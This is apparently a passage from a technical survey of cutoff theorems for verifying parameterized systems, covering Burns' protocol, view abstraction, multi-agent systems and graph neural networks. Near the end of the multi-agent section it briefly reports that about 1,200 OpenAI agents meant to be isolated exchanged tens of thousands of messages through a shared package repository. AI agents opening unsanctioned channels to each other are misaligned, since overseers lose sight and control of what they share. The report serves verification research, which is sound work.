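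For the lock, v is 0, so the method first tries an invariant about single processes and uses a system of two processes. This system has 12 reachable states: four in which *free* is true and both processes are idle or trying, and eight in which *free* is false and exactly one process is critical or exiting. The program discards all information about process 2, which leaves the condition "if *free* is true, process 1 is idle or trying". It then generalizes this condition from process 1 to any process h.

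This condition is not inductive. It allows one process to be critical while another is exiting if *free* is false. The exiting process then sets *free* to true while the other is still critical.

The method next tries pairs, using a system of three processes with 32 reachable states. Discarding process 3 leaves the condition that if process 1 or 2 is critical or exiting, then *free* is false and the other is idle or trying. When applied to every pair of processes, this condition passes the step check and implies mutual exclusion, so the lock is correct at every size. The invariant allows 40 of the 128 possible states of three processes. Eight of those 40 are unreachable because *free* is false but nobody holds the lock, and they don't violate mutual exclusion.

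The theorem strictly requires checking every size from 2 up to the bound, but Pnueli and colleagues check only the bound in their examples. Namjoshi (2007), in *Symmetry and Completeness in the Analysis of Parameterized Systems*, says the proof can be strengthened to justify checking only the bound, but the smaller sizes take little time to check anyway.

Their main case study is a cache protocol supplied by Steve German. Any number of clients ask a central process for shared or exclusive access to a piece of stored data, which may require the central process to cancel other clients' access before granting a request. No client should have exclusive access while another has shared access. The protocol combines conjunctive and disjunctive guards, so the cutoffs of Emerson and Kahlon don't cover it.

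The first invariant tried, about single clients, failed the step check. The authors then added a variable that records which client last received access, and the method found an invariant in 1.97 seconds and checked it in 31.43 seconds. An invariant about pairs worked without the extra variable, but took 15.42 seconds to find and 186.82 seconds to check. Four clients were enough both times, which agrees with the table. With the extra variable there are two shared process numbers, so the bound for single clients is 2 + 2. Without it there is one, so the bound for pairs is 1 + 3. In two faulty versions of the protocol, the method found inductive invariants about pairs, but they did not exclude the forbidden states.

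Arons, Pnueli and colleagues present the method for a large class of systems in *Parameterized Verification with Automatically Computed Inductive Assertions* (2001). *Model checking and abstraction to the aid of parameterized systems (a survey)* lists further successes, including the Illinois cache protocol and a three-stage pipeline, and describes an extension to liveness. The method still needs the restrictions on the form of steps and invariants. *Invisible Invariants in the Spotlight* considers a very weak model of mutual exclusion algorithms, in which processes have no identities but can visit all the others in an arbitrary order. Even in this model, no algorithm can tell whether a set of states described by an arbitrary first-order formula is an invariant.

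### When the generalization fails

A failed step check can mean that the protocol is wrong or only that the program proposed the wrong invariant. Namjoshi explains the second case. An invariant about single processes works only if the steps of one process never break the condition for another. Susan Owicki and David Gries called this non-interference in the 1970s. The reachable states of a small system may lack this property even when some weaker condition has it.

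For the lock, one could test every candidate condition on a single process. The value of *free* and the process's local state give eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 candidates. This number grows too fast for larger templates, so Namjoshi instead computes the strongest condition that works. The calculation starts with the initial combination and adds any combination that the process's own steps or the steps of others can produce, until nothing new appears.

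For the lock, the set of allowed combinations starts with *idle* and *free* true. The process's own steps add *trying* with *free* true, then *critical* and *exiting* with *free* false. Other processes' steps add *idle* and *trying* with *free* false. Because each combination is allowed separately, one process can now be critical while another is exiting. The exiting process sets *free* to true, which adds *critical* with *free* true, and one more step adds *exiting* with *free* true. All eight combinations are now allowed, so the strongest invariant about single processes excludes nothing. A proof of mutual exclusion has to refer to pairs of processes or use an extra variable, such as one that records which process last entered.

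If this method fails, no invariant of the chosen form exists. Namjoshi's program took 0.01 seconds for the lock and 0.03 seconds for Szymanski's algorithm, a harder mutual exclusion protocol. For another protocol, an earlier tool needed 210 seconds and an invariant with nine quantifiers that mixed "for all" and "there exists". After Namjoshi added suitable variables, one "for all" was enough and the calculation took about two seconds. A person still had to choose such variables.

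### Every correct system has a cutoff proof

Namjoshi also proved that the cutoff method is complete for safety properties, meaning that any safety property that holds at every size has a cutoff proof. In a cutoff proof, one checks the property at every size up to some K and shows that each larger system is simulated by one of the systems checked. System B simulates system A if one can pair their states so that every initial state of A has an initial partner in B, every step of A from a paired state has a matching step in B, and partners agree on whether the property holds.

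A cutoff of K = 1 is always enough. If the lock is correct at every size, we can pair a state of the 100-process system with a state of the one-process system whenever no violation is reachable from either. The initial states are partners because both systems are correct. Any step from a paired state leads to a state from which no violation is reachable, so each system can match the other's steps (Namjoshi assumes that every state has at least one next state). Partners agree on the property because it holds in both. The single process does almost nothing that the hundred do, but we compare the systems only on whether mutual exclusion holds.

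Finding a cutoff proof is equivalent to finding an inductive invariant for every size. Given a cutoff proof, the invariant for a large system is the set of its states that have a reachable partner in the small one. This set is inductive because the partners' steps match, and safe because partners agree on the property. Conversely, given an inductive invariant, pairing every state that satisfies it at size n with every state that satisfies it at size 1 gives a cutoff proof.

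This does not contradict undecidability, because the theorem gives no way to find the proof. The pairing above refers to states from which no violation is reachable, and showing that the initial states of every larger system are among them requires proving that those systems are correct. Namjoshi notes that finding a suitable pairing, checking a proposed one and determining whether a protocol has a particular cutoff are all undecidable in general.

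A correct system may also have no invariant of the kind that small instances can settle. For each k, there are only finitely many candidate invariants of the form "for all i₁, …, iₖ" in the class studied by Pnueli and colleagues, and a program can check each one at the bound. If every correct system in the class had such an invariant for some k, the program would find a proof for each system by trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. As explained earlier, that is impossible in an undecidable class, and this class is undecidable because its systems can simulate a two-counter machine. Some correct systems therefore have no such invariant for any k. *Symmetric Proofs of Parameterized Programs* presents a proof system that reuses arguments between parts of a network with the same local shape, and it likewise claims completeness only relative to a class of universally quantified invariants.

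### A cutoff for programs that convert diagrams

Keeping only the named elements also works for programs that have no processes. In *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations*, Lúcio (2026) proves a cutoff theorem for DSLTrans, a language for converting one kind of diagram into another. For example, a DSLTrans program can convert a class diagram in the design notation UML into the structure of a Java program. The size is the number of elements in the input diagram. One property requires that, for every package in the input, the output contains a package declaration created from it.

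The theorem applies only when the conversion rules and the property meet certain restrictions. Each rule matches a bounded number of directly linked elements, so it cannot match chains of arbitrary length. The rules run in ordered layers and may refer only to output from earlier layers. They may add to the output but never delete or change anything, and no rule may depend on the absence of an element. Attributes such as names and numbers take values from finite sets. The property must have the form "for every match of this pattern in the input, a match of that pattern exists in the output", with both patterns of bounded size.

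If the property fails for some large diagram, one match in the input has no counterpart in the output. We can build a smaller counterexample by keeping only the elements of this match, the elements matched by the rules that matter for the property, and any elements these require, such as the package that must contain a class. Because rules only add elements, the smaller input produces only part of the original output, so the counterpart is still missing. The argument fails for a property that forbids something, because deleting input elements may remove the violation.

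Lúcio derives three formulas for the number of elements to keep and uses the smallest result. One of them is

K = p · (1 + (m − 1) · r · d) · (a + 1)

where p is the number of elements in the larger of the property's two patterns, m the most elements that any relevant rule matches, r the number of relevant rules, d the longest chain of dependencies between layers, and a the most additional elements that any element requires. For the property that every UML attribute becomes a Java field, the values are p = 1, m = 3, r = 8, d = 1 and a = 5, so K is 1 · 17 · 6 = 102. The other formulas give 120 and 150. (Another passage in the paper gives 78 for the same property without explaining the difference.)

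A solver could not handle many properties at these sizes, so the tool calculates a separate limit for each type of element. For one UML-to-Java property, K is 735, but no type needs more than six elements, and the proof takes 371 seconds. Lúcio tested 899 properties of 29 conversions. The tool proved 552, found counterexamples to 345 and left two undecided. Lúcio expected many of the failures, and 400 of the 899 properties come from two artificial stress tests, so the totals are weak evidence of how often real conversions contain errors. The tool also replaces unlimited text and numbers with finite sets, so a result about exact values applies to the real program only if the replacement preserves the relevant differences.

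By Lúcio's definition, a rule that refers to earlier output runs only if exactly one suitable element exists, but one step of the proof checks only that at least one does. Suppose an early rule creates a header for each class in a package, and a later rule creates an index for the package if it has exactly one header. A package with two classes then gets no index, but it gets one if a class is deleted. The smaller input produces something that the larger one did not, which the proof assumes cannot happen. Users should therefore make sure that each such reference can have only one possible target.

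Lúcio also tested the limits on twelve properties by raising and lowering them by up to three. In all ten cases with an expected violation, the tool found it at the calculated limits and missed it when the limits were one lower. These results support the implementation for those cases, but no proof assistant has checked the theorem. Lúcio used AI tools to develop both the proofs and the code, and lists a machine-checked proof as future work.

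## Finding a cutoff while the search runs

Many systems have no known cutoff theorem, and an invariant generalized from a small instance may fail the step check. Another approach is to compute every combination of local states that a few processes could have inside a system of any size, and stop once these combinations exclude the bad states. A bound found this way holds only for the system being checked. Abdulla, Haziza and Holík introduced such a method, called view abstraction, in *All for the Price of Few* (2013).

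### Views of Burns' protocol

Their main example is Burns' protocol, a mutual exclusion algorithm for processes in a row. Each process has a flag that the others can read. A process checks that no flag is up on its left, raises its own flag and checks the left again. It then waits until no flag is up on its right and enters its critical section. A process has six states, numbered 1 to 6. Its flag is up in states 4, 5 and 6, and state 6 is the critical section.

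| Move | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | none |
| 2 → 3 | all processes on the left are in 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 → 1 | some process on the left is in 4, 5 or 6 |
| 3 → 4 | none |
| 4 → 5 | all processes on the left are in 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4 → 1 | some process on the left is in 4, 5 or 6 |
| 5 → 6 | all processes on the right are in 1, 2 or 3 |
| 6 → 1 | none |

The protocol mixes "all" guards with "some" guards, so the cutoffs for guarded systems don't cover it.

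A configuration lists the local states from left to right, so 342 means that the first process is in state 3, the second in state 4 and the third in state 2. A view of size k is what remains after deleting all but k processes. The views of 342 with up to two processes are 3, 4, 2, 34, 32 and 42.

For a fixed k, the method builds a set V of views, starting with the views of the initial configurations, in which every process is in state 1. Each round takes every configuration, of any size, whose views are all in V, applies every possible move, and adds the views of the resulting configurations to V. When a round adds nothing new, V contains every view that can occur at any size. It may also contain views that never occur, because a configuration can be unreachable even when each of its views can occur. If every bad configuration contains a view missing from V, the system is safe at every size.

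At the same time, an ordinary model checker searches the configurations of up to k processes for errors. If neither search settles the question, the method increases k by one and starts again.

### Why one extra process is enough

Each round refers to infinitely many configurations, but Abdulla and colleagues prove in their small-model lemma that the method finds the same views if it considers only configurations of at most k + 1 processes.

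To see why, suppose a configuration of 100 processes makes a move that produces a new view of k processes. We keep those k processes and look at their states before the move. The process that moved must be among them, because otherwise the view would already have been in V. If the move has no condition or has an "all" guard, it is also possible with only the k processes, because deleting processes cannot make an "all" guard false. If the move has a "some" guard, the process that makes the guard true may be outside the view, so we keep it too. The resulting configuration has at most k + 1 processes, and all its views are in V because they are also views of the large configuration.

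In the pair 32, for example, the right-hand process can return from state 2 to state 1 only if some process on its left has its flag up, and a process in state 3 does not. If V also contains 34 and 42, the method considers the configuration 342, where the process in state 4 enables the move. This produces 341, which adds the view 31 to V.

The argument works for any system in which each move needs at most a fixed number of other processes to enable it. A broadcast needs only its sender, so k + 1 processes are still enough. If up to m + 1 processes change state together in a meeting, the method must consider k + m processes. Shared variables with finitely many values become part of every view.

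### The run with pairs of processes

With k = 1, the method finds that a process can be in any of the six states. The only view of the bad configuration 66 is 6, which is in V, so the method can't rule out 66. Such a false alarm is called a spurious counterexample.

With k = 2, V starts as {1, 11}. The possible moves from 1, 11 and 111 add the views 2, 12 and 21. The next round adds 3, 22, 13 and 31. Eight rounds later nothing new appears, and V contains every one of the 36 pairs of states except 65 and 66. Therefore, two processes are never critical at the same time in a row of any length.

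One can check this result by hand. For 65 to occur, either the left process must enter state 6 while the right one is in 5, or the right process must enter 5 while the left one is in 6. The guards forbid both. For 66 to occur, one process must enter state 6 last. The left process cannot, because the flag on its right is up. The right process could do so only from 65, which never occurs. Adding more processes cannot make 65 or 66 occur, because these guards are of the "all" kind.

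The 34 remaining pairs form an inductive invariant about pairs of processes. As in Namjoshi's calculation, this invariant is the strongest of its form, so if V does not exclude a bad state, no invariant about groups of k processes excludes it.

### How large k gets in practice

Abdulla and colleagues ran a prototype on a 2.4 GHz laptop. The table leaves out a toy example.

| System | Arrangement | k | Views | Time |
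|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns | row | 2 | 34 | 0.01 s |
| Dijkstra | row | 2 | 93 | 0.07 s |
| Szymanski | row | 2 | 48 | 0.02 s |
| MOSI cache protocol | unordered | 1 | 10 | 0.01 s |
| German's cache protocol | unordered | 6 | 1,890 | 15.3 s |
| German's protocol, simplified | Petri net | 2 | 43 | 0.03 s |
| BH250 | Petri net | 2 | 503 | 2.85 s |
| MOESI cache protocol | Petri net | 1 | 13 | 0.01 s |
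| critical section with a lock | Petri net | 5 | 27 | 0.01 s |
| Kanban | Petri net | 20 or more | unknown | did not finish |
| Percolate | tree | 2 | 34 | 0.05 s |
| tree arbiter | tree | 2 | 88 | 0.7 s |
| leader election | tree | 2 | 74 | 0.1 s |
| token passing | ring | 2 | 2 | 0.01 s |

For trees, k is the depth of a view, so a view with k = 2 can contain seven processes. German's protocol needs k = 6, although Pnueli and colleagues proved it with an invariant about pairs. This is probably because their invariants can refer directly to the client being served, whereas a view that omits this client contains no information about it.

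### Threads that share variables

*Dynamic Cutoff Detection in Parameterized Concurrent Programs* (Kaiser, Kroening and Wahl, 2010) had already presented a method that looks for cutoffs during a search. The method applies to finite-state programs run by any number of identical threads that communicate through shared variables. It determines which thread states are reachable. A thread state consists of the values of the shared variables and the local state of one thread. There are finitely many thread states, and adding threads never makes one unreachable. The reachable set therefore stays the same from some number of threads on, and that number is a cutoff for the program.

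That size is hard to recognise because the set can stay the same over several sizes and then grow. In the broadcast template that fails from size 16 on, for example, the same ten local states are reachable at every size from 6 to 15, and the eleventh, *error*, becomes reachable at 16.

A test on the program's moves can rule out such late growth. If a thread moves from a thread state that is reachable with n threads, its next thread state is also reachable with n threads, because the thread could have made the same move there. But a move that changes a shared variable also changes the thread states of all the other threads. A new thread state can therefore appear only in a thread that is not moving, when another thread changes a shared variable. The method looks for pairs of known thread states from which this would happen. If there are none, n is a cutoff. Otherwise, it searches backwards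 from each pair to find out whether two threads can ever be in those states at the same time.

In the lock with the shared bit *free*, for example, six of the eight thread states are reachable with two processes. In the other two, a process is *critical* or *exiting* while *free* is true. These could arise only if an exiting process set *free* to true while another process was critical or exiting. A backward search from these situations reaches only states in which two processes hold the lock, or one holds it while *free* is true. None of these is an initial state, so the two thread states are unreachable at every size, and 2 is a cutoff.

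According to Abdulla and colleagues, this method always finishes with the right answer, but it covers essentially only Petri nets, a class for which the question is decidable. It cannot handle processes arranged in a row or a tree. Its cutoffs are not always small either. In the Kanban example from Kaiser and colleagues, the search has to go up to at least 20. *Automating Cut-off for Multi-parameterized Systems* (Hanna, 2010) presents Golok, a tool for systems with several types of process, where the number of each type can vary.

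### One system or a whole class

Abdulla and colleagues say their method was inspired by strong empirical evidence that when a system has an error, the error usually appears in small instances. This evidence comes from the systems people have studied and doesn't prove that any particular system is correct. Yang and Li (2010), in *A cut-off approach for bounded verification of parameterized systems*, describe checking smaller sizes as a common way "to find errors without ensuring the full correctness".

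The completed run for Burns' protocol is a proof, but it covers only the eight moves in the table. A cutoff theorem, such as the one for token rings, also covers templates that nobody has written yet.

Suppose we add a ninth move to Burns' protocol that lets a process go from state 4 to state 5 if some process on its left is in state 2. This changes nothing in a system of two processes, because the original rule already allows the move when the only process on the left is in state 2. But with three processes, the system can reach 624. The new move lets the third process go to state 5, because the second is in state 2, and from there it can go to state 6, because no process is on its right. The first and third are then both critical.

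Checking the new version only at size 2, the cutoff for the original Burns' protocol, would miss the error, but rerunning view abstraction would find it. With k = 2, the views 62, 64 and 24 are all in V, so the method considers 624 and adds 65 and then 66 to V. It can no longer prove that the protocol is safe, so it increases k to 3, and the ordinary search finds the error.

### Systems for which no k is enough

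If a system is correct, view abstraction may keep increasing k forever. This is unavoidable for some correct systems, because correctness is undecidable for the class of systems the method takes as input.

One example is a barrier, which makes every thread wait until all the others have arrived. *Parameterized Verification through View Abstraction*, a web page of experiments by Abdulla and colleagues, describes a version in which the first thread to arrive becomes the pivot. Later arrivals wait as long as there is a pivot. Once all threads have arrived, the pivot goes through, and the others may follow. An error occurs if one thread is past the barrier while another has not yet reached it.

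This barrier is correct, but view abstraction cannot prove it for any k. Suppose k is 10. One reachable configuration of 11 threads contains the pivot, five waiting threads and five that have not arrived. Deleting the pivot leaves a view of ten threads, which the method must treat as a complete system. That system has no pivot, so a waiting thread can go through while others have not arrived. The same spurious counterexample exists for every k, because a view of any size can leave out the pivot.

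*View Abstraction* (2015), a tutorial by Abdulla, Haziza and Holík, gives a condition under which the method succeeds. There must be an inductive invariant that excludes the bad states and remains true when any processes are deleted. Such an invariant is determined by the smallest configurations it forbids, and setting k to the size of the largest of these is enough. For Burns' protocol, these are the two-process configurations 65 and 66, so k = 2 is enough. Every correct system has such an invariant if additional processes never prevent a move, as with "some" guards, pairwise meetings, broadcasts and Petri nets. Systems with "all" guards may not have one, although Burns' protocol does.

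The method may need too much computation even when it is sure to succeed eventually. For example, Kanban is a Petri net, so some k is enough, but the sets of configurations are already too large at k = 20.

In *Block Me If You Can!* (2014), Abdulla, Haziza and Holík add context to the views to handle systems like the barrier. A view can then record that a pivot exists elsewhere in the system, which rules out the false alarm. They report that this method verified a detailed model of Szymanski's mutual exclusion protocol, apparently the first automatic proof for that model.

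### Guards that a program checks one process at a time

In all the guarded systems above, a process checks the others and makes its move in a single step. This is the atomicity assumption. Real programs usually check the other processes in a loop, and those processes can change state before the loop ends.

A proof that assumes a process checks all the others and moves in a single step may not hold for a system where these are separate steps. For example, a lock that lets a process enter its critical section only while no other process is in one guarantees mutual exclusion only under this assumption. Without it, two processes trying to enter can each check the other before either moves, find that the other is not in its critical section, and both enter.

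Abdulla, Ben Henda and colleagues, in *Handling Parameterized Systems with Non-Atomic Global Conditions* (2008), call the atomicity assumption unrealistic and note that all existing automatic methods made it. They replace each guard with an exchange of messages. Before moving, a process sends a request to all the others, and each replies if it satisfies the condition. A process may change state after replying, so its reply can be out of date by the time the requesting process moves. They use this model to verify versions of Burns' and Dijkstra's protocols without the atomicity assumption, along with Lamport's distributed mutual exclusion protocol and a two-phase commit protocol for databases.

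View abstraction handles loops in a simpler way, by recording which processes each loop has already checked. A process running a loop has three possible moves:

- it marks a process that it has not yet checked and that satisfies the condition;
- it leaves the loop early because a process that it has not yet checked violates the condition;
- it finishes the loop because it has marked every process in the range.

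In the faulty lock, each process marks the other and then finishes its loop, so the ordinary search finds the error with two processes.

A view now contains up to k processes and the marks between them. Configurations of k + 1 processes are still enough because leaving the loop early requires at most one process outside the view. Finishing the loop requires every process in the range to have a mark, and deleting processes cannot make this false. The model lets a loop check processes in any order, so a proof also covers programs that always check from left to right. An error in the model may depend on an order that the real program never uses, so the user has to compare the failing run with the code.

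## Bounding the number of agents that share a neural network

A cutoff question arises for a neural system only if its size can grow. An image classifier that reads a fixed number of pixels has no larger versions to check. Three kinds of neural system can grow. A system can contain a varying number of agents that each run a copy of the same network. A graph neural network applies the same weights at every node of a graph, which can have any number of nodes. A transformer applies the same weights to every token (a word or part of a word) of a text, which can have any length.

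Groups of agents are closest to the systems in the classical theorems, because each agent is a copy of one template.

### Agents that act alone or all together

In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) proved a cutoff for agents without neural networks. Their agent template has finitely many states and two kinds of action. An asynchronous action changes the state of only one agent. All agents perform a synchronous action together, and only if every agent's current state allows it. An agent's next state depends only on its own state and the action, so agents never see each other's states. However, one agent can prevent the others from performing a synchronous action if its own state doesn't allow it.

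The properties concern all runs, don't use the "next step" operator, and begin with "for all" quantifiers over different agents. They can also refer to what an agent knows. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every reachable state of the whole system where that agent's own state is the same as it is now. The cutoff is the number of agents named in the property, so only that size needs to be checked.

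Suppose a property names two agents in a system of 100. As with conjunctive guards, we can delete the other 98 from any run, because fewer agents then have to be ready for each synchronous action. To turn a run of two agents into a run of 100, we let the 98 extra agents copy agent 1. Each time agent 1 moves alone, they make the same move right after it, so they are ready for every synchronous action that agent 1 is ready for. As in token rings, this delay doesn't affect whether a formula without "next" holds.

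The model allows all agents to do nothing at any step, so the proof doesn't need the extra process that kept runs going under conjunctive guards. But the model therefore also allows a run in which nothing ever happens, which makes a property such as "every robot eventually halts" false at every size.

In the paper's example, each robot moves along its own track with positions 0 to 7, and its sensor may be wrong by one position in either direction. The robot should stop in the goal region, positions 2 to 4, so it halts once its sensor reads 3 or more. A reading of 3 or more means the robot has reached at least position 2, and at position 4 the reading is always at least 3, so the robot stops within the region. A synchronous action ensures that no robot moves twice before the others have moved once.

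| Property | Cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a robot in the goal region never leaves it | 1 | true |
| a robot at position 0 or 1 has not halted | 1 | true |
| a robot that has halted knows that any other robot is in the goal region | 2 | true |
| a robot that has halted knows that any other robot has halted | 2 | false |

The last property fails because two robots at the same position may have different sensor readings. For the third property, the system of two robots has 201 states, and the check took less than 0.1 seconds. Without the cutoff, checking 30 robots took 18 seconds, checking 60 took 868 seconds, and checking 90 did not finish within an hour.

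The cutoff is small because these agents can do little. Kouvaros and Lomuscio point out that an agent cannot react differently to different actions of its environment. In *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, they widened the class of systems, and in *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (2016), they gave cutoff procedures for three classes of interaction. In *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, they and their colleagues consider systems that agents can join and leave while the system is running.

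### Adding a trained network

The 2013 proof doesn't depend on how the template selects its actions, so a trained network could select them without changing the cutoff. But networks usually process observations of their surroundings, and the 2013 model doesn't include observations. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) adds them.

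In their model, each agent has a private state and a percept, which is the output of its network. All agents and the environment act at the same time. A hand-written rule lists the actions that an agent's state and percept allow, and the agent takes one of them. Its next private state depends on its current state, its own action, the environment's action and the set of actions that occurred anywhere in the system. The network then takes the agent's state and the environment's state as input and outputs the next percept.

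The set shows which actions occurred, but not which agents performed them or how many did. An agent can therefore detect that somebody is on guard, or that nobody is. For processes that move one at a time, combining these two tests makes the question undecidable. Here all agents move together, so an extra agent can start in the same state as agent 1 and take the same actions at the same moments, which adds nothing to the set. Its network has the same weights as agent 1's and receives the same input, so it produces the same percept. Every run of a small system is therefore also possible in a larger one.

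This argument assumes only that the network computes a fixed function and that every agent uses the same one. The number of layers, the weights and the training make no difference.

To cover all larger systems at once, Kouvaros and colleagues replace the unnamed agents with one abstract agent, called the zero-one agent. For each local state, it records whether at least one unnamed agent is in that state. Since a local state can contain any number of agents, they may split among the allowed actions in any way. The abstract system can imitate every run of every larger system. Conversely, for any fixed number of steps, some real system has enough agents to imitate the abstract one.

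The properties refer to a fixed number of steps, as in "after five steps", because without a limit the problem is undecidable even for a fixed number of agents. If a property names m agents and concerns all runs, the user checks it on the abstract system of m ordinary agents and the zero-one agent. If this check succeeds, the property holds for every system with m + 1 or more agents. The paper's method also includes checking the system of exactly m agents, but this is unnecessary because, by the copying argument, any faulty run of m agents is also possible with m + 1.

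If the property is that some run exists, checking size m is enough to tell whether it holds at every size, because larger systems can repeat the run. If the property fails at size m, larger systems may still have such a run. The paper defines an emergence threshold as a size from which a property always holds. To find one, the user increases the number of agents until the system can imitate the abstract system for the required number of steps. If the property still fails there, it fails at every size.

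The reduction to agents 1 and 2 requires the quantified variables to refer to different agents. The paper's definition also lets two variables stand for the same agent, in which case the reduction gives the wrong answer for "on some run, i is alive and j is dead".

### A colony that needs a guard

The paper's experiment is a game in which a colony needs at least one guard at every step. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. An agent loses 2 points by guarding and gains 1 by resting while somebody else guards. If nobody guards, every agent loses 3. An agent with no points is dead. The network takes an agent's health as input and determines whether that agent volunteers. A volunteer may guard or rest, while other living agents can only rest.

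The network has two hidden layers of four neurons each and fewer than 40 parameters. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning in a colony of four agents that all used the same network. They then checked whether, on some run, two given agents are still alive after a certain number of steps.

| Agents | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes, 0.09 s | no, 1.46 s | no, 5.49 s | no, 61.47 s |
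| 3 | yes, 0.13 s | yes, 0.30 s | yes, 0.52 s | yes, 133.28 s |
| 4 | yes, 0.53 s | yes, 1.19 s | yes, 2.31 s | yes, 4.28 s |
| 5 | yes, 1.15 s | yes, 3.41 s | yes, 17.74 s | yes, 95.83 s |
| 6 | yes, 5.09 s | yes, 17.58 s | over an hour | over an hour |

For three to five steps, the emergence threshold is 3, and the theorem extends this result to colonies of every larger size. Under the rules of the game, guarding once uses up as much health as resting twice restores, so in the long run an agent can guard at most one step in three. The threshold is 3 because that is the smallest number of agents that can cover every step by taking turns.

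The second property requires two or three given agents to be alive on every run, and it fails after one step. All agents start as volunteers, so they may all rest, and each then loses its 3 points. The starting percept is part of the template, so this run exists regardless of how the network was trained. The completed checks of the abstract system took between 0.66 seconds and 37 minutes, but the checks for three and six steps did not finish within an hour.

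The game is a weak test of the neural part of the method. Health is a whole number from 0 to 4, so the network has only five possible inputs, and a five-row table could replace it. Six agents have 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations of health values, which an ordinary model checker could explore quickly. The long run times therefore come more from how the tool encodes the network than from the difficulty of the game.

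### The network still has to be verified

The theorem reduces a colony of any size to a small system, which the user must still verify with the network inside it. The experiment used a tool based on the method in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues. The method translates a question about runs of bounded length into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each neuron in the guarding network outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For each neuron, one unknown with the value 0 or 1 can record which case applies, and the remaining constraints are linear.

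A five-step run with three agents evaluates the network 15 times, and so involves 120 of these unknowns. In the worst case, the solver's work grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. A cutoff limits how many copies of the network the solver has to consider, but it doesn't make one large network easier to verify. Kouvaros's *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* likewise describes separate methods for unbounded numbers of agents and for the robustness of a single network.

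Researchers who fix the number of agents have verified larger networks. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, study recurrent networks, which keep a memory from one step to the next. One of their networks, with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons, lands a simulated spacecraft. Checking the spacecraft's angle after ten steps took between 396 and 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for an earlier exact method. They also proved some properties for an unlimited number of steps. For example, they showed in less than 12 seconds that a network with two layers of 16 neurons keeps a pole balanced forever under a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics. Some other checks timed out after 10,000 seconds.

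Their multi-agent test has either two or four agents, which must cover the same number of landmarks. The networks have two recurrent layers of eight neurons. Each network takes as input the positions of all agents and landmarks, which is 4n numbers for n agents, so it needs 8 inputs for two agents and 16 for four. A network with 8 inputs cannot run in the four-agent system, so each size needs a different network. The two systems have no common template, and a result for two agents doesn't carry over to four.

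The obstacle to a cutoff is the input that grows with n. Memory alone would not prevent one, because the 2024 model already lets a network read its previous percept. Many other designs have no cutoff theory yet, and Gutierrez writes in *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that formal foundations for systems of this kind "remain limited".

### What the agents may learn about each other

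A designer can keep the input width fixed by summarising the other agents, but the theorem allows only some summaries. The input can include whether any agent is on guard, but not the share of agents on guard, because copying an agent can change that share. If one of two agents is on guard, the share is a half. Adding a copy of the agent on guard raises it to two thirds, so the networks receive a different input and may produce different percepts.

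Rules that depend on the number of agents doing something cause the same problem. Suppose the colony's food runs out when more than 50 agents rest at once. Colonies of up to 50 agents can't run out this way, but larger ones can, even if the property refers to only two agents. The model allows messages from a fixed finite set if the other agents learn only that somebody sent them. It doesn't allow private messages to a particular agent.

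Agents may also communicate through a channel that the designer didn't intend. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared package repository, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, which evaluates AI systems. A cutoff proof that assumed isolated agents would not have applied to that system.

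## Bounding the graphs on which a graph neural network must be checked

In the last section, every agent received the same information about the rest of the group. In a graph neural network, each node receives information only from its neighbours, so the result depends on the shape of the graph as well as its size. Chemists use such networks on molecules, where the nodes are atoms, and social networks use them to recommend people. A user may want to know whether a trained network is correct on every graph, or how to train one so that success on small graphs guarantees success on large ones.

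### One rule for every node

Each node v starts with a list of numbers x_v, its label. In every layer, all nodes update their numbers at once by the same rule, which Sälzer (2026), in *Degree-Bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*, writes in essentially this form:

new x_v = N(x_v, Σ x_u), where the sum runs over all neighbours u of v

N is a small feedforward network whose trained weights may differ between layers but are the same at every node. After the last layer, the graph neural network accepts v if a certain number at v reaches a threshold.

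For example, suppose every label is 0 or 1 and a single layer computes t(s − 2). Here s is the sum of the neighbours' labels, and t is the truncated ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1. If the threshold is 1, the network accepts exactly the nodes with at least three neighbours labelled 1.

Some networks also have a global readout, which gives N the sum over all nodes in the graph as another input. Others replace the sum with a mean, a maximum or a minimum.

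In the terms used so far, N is the process template, and the graph determines which copies communicate. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so it doesn't show which neighbour contributed which number, and renaming the nodes doesn't change the numbers they get. In *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*, Schwarzentruber (2025) proves a stronger statement using colour refinement, which repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and its neighbours' colours. If two nodes have the same colour after t rounds, the network gives them the same numbers after t layers, even if they belong to different graphs.

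In a ring of any size whose nodes all have the same label, every node has two neighbours that look exactly like it, so all nodes keep the same colour. For a network without global readout, checking such a ring of three nodes is therefore enough to cover every larger one. This fails with global readout, because the sum over all nodes grows with the ring.

Information also travels only one step per layer. In a network with L layers and no global readout, the result at v depends only on nodes at most L steps away, and we can delete the rest of the graph. If every node has at most three neighbours, this leaves at most 3 · 2ᴸ − 2 nodes, which is 10 for two layers and 3,070 for ten. This bound is a cutoff for any property that relates a node's result to its own label.

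The bound no longer holds without a limit on the number of neighbours. If we change the example to t(s − 999,999), the smallest graph with an accepted node has 1,000,001 nodes, although the network takes only a few more digits to write down.

### Which networks an algorithm can verify

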